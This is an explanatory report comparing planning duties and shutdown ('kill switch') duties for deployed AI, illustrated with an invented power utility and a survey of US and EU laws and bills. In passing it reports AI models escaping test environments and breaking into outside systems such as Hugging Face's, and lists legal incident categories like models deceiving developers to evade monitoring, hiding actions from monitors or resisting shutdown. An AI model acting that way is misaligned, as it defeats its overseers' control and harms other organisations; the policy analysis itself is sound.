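# Management-based and prescriptive regulation for keeping deployed AI under control

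## Two kinds of rule for keeping AI under control

Management-based and prescriptive regulation are two ways for a government to make companies control dangerous activities. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and follow that plan. The firm chooses the measures, and the rule does not require a particular result. A prescriptive rule names a measure, device or capability that the firm must have. American regulators have applied both kinds of rule to food plants, chemical works and pipelines for decades. Legislators now write both into laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI), where some provisions require a company to write a risk plan and others require it to be able to shut down an AI system.

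### Two Mondays at a power company

Northfork Power, an invented company, owns the lines and substations of a mid-sized region. It has bought an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, from an outside AI laboratory. The laboratory is the developer because it built the model, and Northfork is the deployer because it uses it. The agent forecasts demand and, based on its forecasts, opens and closes breakers at forty substations so that no line overloads.

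That puts Northfork somewhat ahead of reported practice. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the US Department of Energy is funding tools that go further by supporting grid operators in real time.

Suppose a law takes effect on Monday that imposes only a duty to plan. Northfork's safety manager meets with the control-room operators, the network engineers and someone from the developer. They list the ways the agent could do harm: it could act on a faulty sensor reading and overload a line, an intruder could feed it false instructions, or an update from the developer could change its behaviour overnight. They judge how likely and how severe each one is, choose a countermeasure, and write down who is responsible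 for it and how they would notice if it stopped working. They may decide that an operator must approve every switching action above a certain voltage, and they may or may not include an off switch. By evening they have half a draft of the plan and a schedule of meetings, but they have not yet changed how the agent runs.

Now suppose the law requires only an off switch, a way for Northfork to disconnect the agent from the breakers and return the lines to human operators. An engineer finds that all the agent's commands pass through one gateway, fits a manual cut-off there and tries it on a quiet substation. The cut-off takes four seconds, but the operator on duty then needs eleven minutes to take over, because nobody has switched that substation by hand since spring. There is more to fix, but by evening Northfork has a cut-off that an inspector could ask to see work. But the rule hasn't required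 anyone at Northfork to think about the faulty sensor.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) provides a real model for both duties. The bill as introduced included a shutdown duty for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the enacted version kept only a duty to write a risk management policy.

### A map of the rule types

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A management-based rule applies while the firm plans. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, applies while the firm acts. It specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. A performance-based rule applies to the output. It sets a result the firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how.

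Their account of food safety shows how much a planning rule can require without prescribing specific measures. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat plant must trace its process from start to finish and find the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard. It must set a limit for each point, monitor whether the limits are met, correct any breach and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and equipment and does not need advance approval for its plan, though inspectors can later find the plan inadequate.

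Some planning rules require less. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but not to carry out the plan (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, note the same gap in other management-based rules. A study of the Massachusetts law therefore measures what happens when firms have to plan but have no legal duty to act on their conclusions.

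The most careful classification comes from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, convened the committee that wrote the report at the request of the federal pipeline regulator. The chapter classifies rules by whether they command an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they target one contributor to the harm ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). These distinctions give four types of rule, shown here with the committee's examples and their counterparts at Northfork.

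| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One step (micro)** | Prescriptive rule. Committee: install a particular type of valve. Northfork: install a switch that cuts the agent off from the breakers. | Performance-based rule. Committee: show that all occupants can leave a building in a set time. Northfork: show that operators can take back the lines within five minutes. |
| **Whole system (macro)** | Management-based rule. Committee: establish and execute a safety management program. Northfork: analyse how the agent could cause harm, write a plan and follow it. | General duty or liability. Committee: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards. Northfork: pay for any blackout that the agent causes. |

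Many officials call management-based rules "performance-based" because both kinds leave firms some freedom, but a firm can satisfy a management-based rule without achieving any particular level of safety. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), written by a committee member and the committee's staff director, stresses that management-based rules do not require a demonstrable reduction in the risk of major accidents. These rules are also quite prescriptive in one sense, since they tell managers how to manage.

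Shutdown duties are also hard to classify. "Install this switch" plainly specifies a means, while "Be able to return to human control within five minutes" looks more like the evacuation example, which the committee counts as an end. The difference affects how much engineering freedom Northfork has. It matters less for the comparison with planning, because both versions single out one capability in advance and an outsider can test whether the firm has it. Both can reasonably be called prescriptive, though a shutdown duty can include a performance standard.

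Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this classification to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They call rules in the two micro cells "guardrails" and management-based rules "leashes", and they argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for guardrails to be the main approach. They mostly criticize fixed requirements, such as a ban on some use, a required design or a uniform test. That criticism does not fit an off switch well. An off switch is a fixed requirement, but it does not restrict what the agent may do in normal operation, and it helps a human keep hold of what they would call the leash.

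### What control over deployed AI covers

Stopping a system is only part of controlling it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a fairly full list of the parts. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment, such as Northfork's breakers.

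The first step in controlling an AI system is to see what it does. CISA advises operators to inventory their AI components, log inputs and outputs with timestamps, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. But Wilden quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

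Operators can next limit the AI's access by sending data out of the control network to it, so that it never has a standing connection into the network, and by keeping a human in the loop wherever it would act directly on equipment. By this standard, Northfork's agent is already a risky deployment. CISA warns that problems with such active systems can escalate before operators notice them, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

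A shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means to stop a deployed AI system, cut off its users' access or suspend some of its functions. Northfork may often prefer a graduated response, which is a set of steps short of full shutdown. It could slow the agent down, disable its switching function but keep its forecasts, or go back to last month's version. Northfork's shutdown switch disconnects one agent from one grid, whereas the developer's could take the model away from every customer at once, including utilities that want to keep using it.

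The last part is returning the work to people or to a backup. CISA recommends mechanisms for reverting to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds set in advance. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. That was the problem during Northfork's eleven minutes, when the switch worked but the operator was out of practice.

### Having a switch and deciding to use it

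A company can have a shutdown capability and still not use it when it should. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine what she was. The human operator in the car, whose job was to take over if the system failed, had the means to stop the car but was allegedly watching television on her phone.

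The decision could be harder at Northfork. The agent might start switching lines in an unfamiliar pattern at six in the evening during a heat wave. It may have found a clever way to carry the load, or it may be about to black out a city. Cutting it off would leave operators who are short of practice running forty substations at the hour of highest demand. To decide well, the shift supervisor needs logs she can read, a threshold the company agreed on beforehand, the authority to act without phoning an executive, and a fallback she trusts.

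A rule that requires only the switch does not ensure any of those things, while a good plan could cover all of them. However, a plan may rely on a switch that nobody has tested.

### Which duty does the work

Regulators in high-hazard industries seldom use only one type of rule. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the 2018 report, describes how the US pipeline regulator uses different rules for different hazards. Corrosion of steel pipe is well understood and has a standard remedy, so the regulator requires operators to protect the metal with a low electric current. To prevent pipes from bursting, it sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets designers choose the steel and wall thickness. Damage from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so operators must join a call-before-you-dig service and write their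 own damage-prevention plan.

AI laws mix types as well, so labelling a whole law as one type explains little. It is more useful to identify which duty makes a firm do something it would not otherwise have done. For example, a law might require Northfork to write a plan and specify that the plan include a tested means of full shutdown. Although this is formally a planning law, the shutdown requirement could account for most of the change in the control room.

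A performance-based rule can temporarily have the effect of a prescriptive one, and the National Academies give an example from vehicle regulation. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit for one exhaust gas by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters, because no other available technology met the limit.

Verification is a check by someone outside the firm that a plan is adequate and followed, or that a device works. The work it takes also differs from duty to duty. When the National Academies studied the US offshore regulator, it had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 oil and gas facilities, and they used checklists to make over 20,000 inspections a year. Canada's pipeline regulator, by contrast, reported that auditing one operator's management systems could take almost a year.

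### Documents, conduct and harm

Studies of regulation measure three different outcomes, which are easily confused. The first is documents, which at Northfork would mean that the plan exists, has the required headings and is signed. The second is conduct, such as whether operators now approve high-voltage switching and practise manual control every month. The third is harm, the outcome people ultimately care about, which here means blackouts, injuries and damaged equipment.

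A firm can meet a rule's documentation requirements without changing its operations. This is called paper compliance, or "pencil-whipping" in the offshore industry. The equivalent under a prescriptive rule is a shutoff switch that appears on the wiring diagram but has never cut anything off.

Changed conduct does not guarantee less harm either. In a 1998 study cited by the National Academies, Chinander and colleagues looked at firms that had to write risk plans for hazardous chemicals. Some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold at which the rule applied. This raised the risk, because some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage.

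Harm is the best measure of a rule's effect, but it is the hardest to use when disasters are rare. Suppose one in 200 companies like Northfork has a catastrophic failure each year, and a new rule halves that risk. Among 100 companies over five years, one would expect 2.5 failures without the rule and 1.25 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, or hide it. The committee noted another difficulty with planning rules: most firms already had some system for managing risk, so only the improvement can be attributed to the rule. As a partial remedy, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that regulators track near misses and other warning signs, but concedes that these may correlate too weakly with major accidents to serve as enforceable targets. The same chapter judged in 2018 that there was a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work,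 and where.

### Kinds of evidence

Three kinds of study can inform the choice between management-based rules, which require plans, and prescriptive rules, which require devices such as switches. Quasi-experiments compare firms under a rule with similar firms not under it, without assigning the rule at random. They can show that the regulated firms did better, but some other difference between the two groups may be the reason. Randomised experiments remove that doubt by using a lottery to decide, for instance, which plants get inspected, but they usually test how compliance is checked rather than the rule itself. Accident counts from before and after a device became compulsory can show whether it prevents the accident it was built to prevent, but they reveal little about dangers that no device was designed for.

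Audits, accident inquiries and interviews can trace how a failure developed within a firm. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because inquiries begin only after something has gone wrong. AI companies publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks, and reviews of these documents show what a company has promised but not what its staff do. Records of AI incidents and enforcement document actual conduct, but only when somebody noticed and disclosed it. Shutdowns of AI systems, and drills for them, show how long a stop takes and what breaks, though there are too few cases to calculate a meaningful average.

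Much of the strongest evidence comes from regulation of pollution, workplaces, food, transport and finance rather than AI. How far a finding from a meat plant applies to Northfork depends on why the rule worked at the plant. If it led managers to look for hazards they had previously ignored, it could well do the same in a control room. The finding applies less to an agent whose developer can replace the underlying model overnight if the rule worked because the plant's process stayed the same long enough for the plan to remain accurate.

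## What AI laws and bills require: plans, shutdown capabilities or both

American legislators have tried at least three times since 2024 to require companies to keep a shutdown capability for AI. California's governor vetoed the first attempt, Montana's legislature removed the second from a bill before passing it, and the third is a bill in Congress. By contrast, California, New York and Montana have each enacted a duty to write a risk plan. The European Union put both duties into a single law.

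Most of these laws and bills also impose other duties, such as reporting accidents or hiring an auditor. These duties often determine whether anyone outside the company would find out that a plan lacks substance or a shutdown capability doesn't work.

### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024. It covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by giving one of those models substantial further training at a cost above $10 million. Most of its duties fell on developers and began before training started.

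One plainly prescriptive duty required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only those under the developer's control. A developer that had published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, would not have been in breach if other people kept running downloaded copies. The bill set no time limit for "promptly" and did not require a drill.

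SB 1047 would have given the developer, but not Northfork, the ability to shut down the AI agent that opens and closes breakers at this invented utility. A full shutdown would have stopped the agent's forecasts as well as its control of the lines. The bill addressed this problem only by requiring the developer to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

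Once a data centre customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, the company running the computing cluster would also have had to be able to promptly shut down whatever that customer was using to train or operate models. A cluster was defined as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The ability to shut down a customer's computing would have been most useful where the developer could not stop its own model, or refused to.

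Under the planning duty, a developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect before training a model. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards and its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance and review it every year. The protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which few of the later laws and bills require.

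Besides requiring a plan and a shutdown capability, the bill would have imposed something close to a general duty. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its plan, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company with a weak plan could therefore have lost money in court even if the plan had all the required headings.

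From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

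### What the veto objected to

In his veto message of September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which AI models the bill covered. He argued that a model's cost and computing power are poor guides to its danger, because a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He feared that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security", and he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

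The veto message does not mention the shutdown duty. Newsom did not reject planning either, since he wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a shutdown duty was unacceptable in itself. However, his complaint about deployment is relevant to Northfork. The bill would have imposed the same duties for a model that writes birthday poems as for one that switches power lines if the same amount of computing power had gone into both, and it would have imposed none on the utility in either case.

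### SB 53 keeps the plan and drops the switch

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Although he had criticized computing thresholds, the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, without the vetoed bill's cost test. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

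A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

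This is a management-based rule. It goes further than the Massachusetts toxics law, which required firms to plan but not to act on their plans, because a company that departs from its own framework breaks the law. But it is less exacting about what the framework must contain. For instance, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, and one that wrote that it rarely used them would arguably have met this requirement.

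SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill contrasted it with SB 1047, which would have required shutdown capabilities and third-party audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 included yearly outside audits from 2030, but they were removed. A developer can still commit to a shutdown capability in its published framework. If it writes that it can withdraw a model from all customers within an hour, it must then be able to do so. But this obligation gives its lawyers a reason to write something vaguer. The company may also change the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

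The reporting duties give outsiders something to compare with the framework:

- When it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
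- Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it.
- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments in September 2025 limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The same amendments reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

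That maximum is now $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a company can be penalized for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with its own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The attorney general brings the cases. The law also bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a breach and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

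*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The law provides more fully for company planning and disclosure than for public checking. Officials can read a company's documents and punish false statements, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether its framework is adequate. Separately, reviews of companies' disclosures have begun to examine whether companies follow their frameworks.

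California has since started to build the missing system of independent review. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. A framework and a registry do not by themselves require developers to submit their safety plans for independent review.

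### New York and Illinois follow

Ziosi credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match California's law more closely.

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a general duty like the one in SB 1047. The agreed version dropped that ban and kept the duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later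 ones. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and like California's, they include no shutdown capability.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill is almost the reverse of SB 53 because it would require a shutdown capability but no plan.

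The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers that system to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue test is narrower than California's, which counts a company's income from every source. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

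Within the same 90 days the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce outputs;
2. terminate users' access to the system;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as risky;
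4. shut the system down.

The third action is more selective than anything in SB 1047. A developer that suspected an intruder of feeding false instructions to Northfork's agent could cut off that one account without affecting other utilities. The bill does not say how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference, so the department's rule would have to define the difference.

The bill requires the department to consider a graduated response when it writes the rule, but not to adopt one. The suggested steps include slowing the system down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement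 from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says the bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but throttling is not among the bill's four mandatory actions. The final rule could therefore require only the blunter measures, although the gentler ones would often serve a utility such as Northfork better.

The mandatory rule is due 90 days after enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. The rule could therefore bind companies three months before they see the standards.

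The emergency power would apply once the department, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It could then order the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Others involve no harm, such as interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, that last category could cover many ordinary malfunctions, so keeping orders reasonable would depend largely on the proportionality requirement.

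A company under an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them. It must then confirm to the department that it has complied, and the department must check by audit, on-site inspection or similar means. This is the strongest verification clause in the American texts, but it applies after an emergency. Before an emergency, the department can investigate and demand documents, but the bill does not require it to test whether a company's shutdown switch works.

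The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Ignoring a shutdown order for a week could therefore cost $140 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

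Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to a recent breach in which AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* rule out the breach as the origin of the bill's text. The posted draft is dated July 13, but Hugging Face didn't disclose the intrusion until July 16, and OpenAI didn't identify its models' part in it until July 21.

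The bill's text does not fit the breach especially well either. The models got out during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion may have ended when the models left the controlled environment, or it may cover the whole episode as a test. The bill also may not cover models that a company has not yet released, because its duties apply to technology that a company makes available to others. Its sponsors were writing about deployed systems, and the draft is clearer for those.

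### California's November 2026 report

Newsom returned to the shutdown question two years after his veto. He issued an executive order on September 18 after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend how to require a kill switch. It also asked them how to make independent verification of companies' safety frameworks compulsory, and how to bring "a range of loss-of-control incidents" within the reporting rules. This last request suggests that SB 53's injury-based definition had excluded some of the year's most alarming events.

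The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A further proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

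Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The state could use its own power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. A month earlier, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

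The new recommendation's main advance on SB 1047 is that a developer would have to demonstrate that its shutdown works, much as Northfork's engineer did when she tried the cut-off on a quiet substation. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability and a yearly audit, which had to follow state regulations and best practice, but its text did not require a demonstration. How much a demonstration proved would depend on its terms, since stopping a spare copy of a model in a laboratory is much easier than withdrawing one from thousands of paying customers.

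The recommended baseline standards are harder to classify. They might require every developer to test for certain dangers, which would be prescriptive, or set a level of risk that no model may exceed, which would be performance-based. Either would move California away from SB 53, under which each company writes its own standard. None of this is law, and legislators could not introduce bills on it before they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to enact fuller incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

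### The European Union requires both

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes both a management-based rule and a requirement for a stop function. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for not taking use into account. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in running an electricity supply, so an agent that opens breakers to prevent overloads would probably qualify if Northfork were in Europe.

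Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also estimate how serious they are, take measures against them and test the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable, which goes beyond pure planning. But the provider is the first to judge whether it is acceptable, so the duty still works mainly as a planning rule.

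Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a power grid, the safe state may well be lines under manual control rather than just an agent that has stopped acting. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about what a given system needs.

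The shutdown clauses in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act cover a developer's ability to withdraw its own model. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead gives the stop function to whoever is overseeing the system in use, in this case Northfork's control room. Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That requirement comes closer than any of the American texts to addressing the problem of an operator who has a stop button but is out of practice or afraid to press it.

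Outside verification is weaker, because for most of the listed high-risk uses, including those in electricity, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The delay would apply to both the plan required by Article 9 and the stop button required by Article 14.

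Providers of general-purpose models, such as the one underneath Northfork's agent, have had separate duties since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to providers that don't sign. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses each model against it before release, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It also commits to outside evaluation in many cases, which SB 53 does not require. Deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

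The chapter is mostly management-based. Under it, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable should act, if necessary by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The plan implies a shutdown capability, since a company can hardly withdraw a model it cannot switch off, but the chapter does not require a separate shutdown device that someone could test. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

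### How Montana's shutdown clause disappeared

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* mainly restricts the state's power to regulate people's use of computing. Its clause on infrastructure is an exception. That clause is also the nearest American equivalent to a rule for Northfork, because it applies to the deployer.

The bill as introduced in 2025 dealt with AI systems that wholly or partly control critical infrastructure. A deployer had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause. The bill also required planning. The deployer had to implement a risk management policy, review it every year and test it, and the policy had to include a fallback so that the facility could keep running without the AI. Together, these provisions covered both the four seconds Northfork's cut-off took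 and the eleven minutes its operator took.

The enacted version dropped nearly all of those requirements, including the duty to be able to return to human control, the fallback, the test and the yearly review. A deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements is enough.

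The amendment therefore both replaced a prescriptive rule with a management-based one and removed detail from the planning duty, which had been the more detailed of the two. Much like the Massachusetts toxics law, the remaining clause requires a company to develop a policy but does not expressly require it to follow one. Northfork could comply by writing a competent policy a month after the agent took over the breakers.

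### The White House accord

The federal executive branch has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies made such commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. "What's In A Name?", by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that the title refers to AI in general, which an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call "Super Intelligence".

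On December 3 the White House set deadlines for AI oversight measures, according to Reuters (December 2026) in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by January 31, 2027. Until then, auditors have few shared criteria for passing or failing a company. It is not yet clear whether the standards will require a plan, a shutdown capability or neither.

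### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Capability duties" means duties to have a particular means of control.

| Instrument | Status | Planning duties | Capability duties | Who verifies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Write, publish and follow a safety protocol, including conditions for a shutdown | Prompt full shutdown by developers; shutdown of customers' computing by cluster operators | Yearly independent auditor; attorney general | For harm or imminent threat: 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
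| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | None | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; duties start January 2027 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | None | Attorney general; new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million |
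| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | None | Stop inference, end access, suspend particular users, shut down; graduated steps for consideration | Department of Homeland Security, which must check compliance after an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for violating an order |
| California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations, November 2026 | Containment protocols; state baseline standards | Demonstrated ability to shut down; state power to order it | Licensed independent auditors | None yet |
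| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; duties originally due August 2026, postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 proposed | Risk management system (Article 9) | Human oversight with a stop function (Article 14) | Mostly the provider itself; national authorities afterwards | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU general-purpose AI code, safety chapter | Voluntary; underlying duties in force since August 2025 | Safety framework and a report on each model | No separate shutdown duty; withdrawal where risk is unacceptable | AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the act |
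| Montana Right to Compute Act | Enacted 2025 | Develop a risk management policy after deployment | None; removed before enactment | Nobody named | None named |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams by December 31; standards for internal controls due January 31, 2027 | None announced | Outside auditors, to be hired by December 31 | None |

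## Theory: when each kind of rule should change what a firm does

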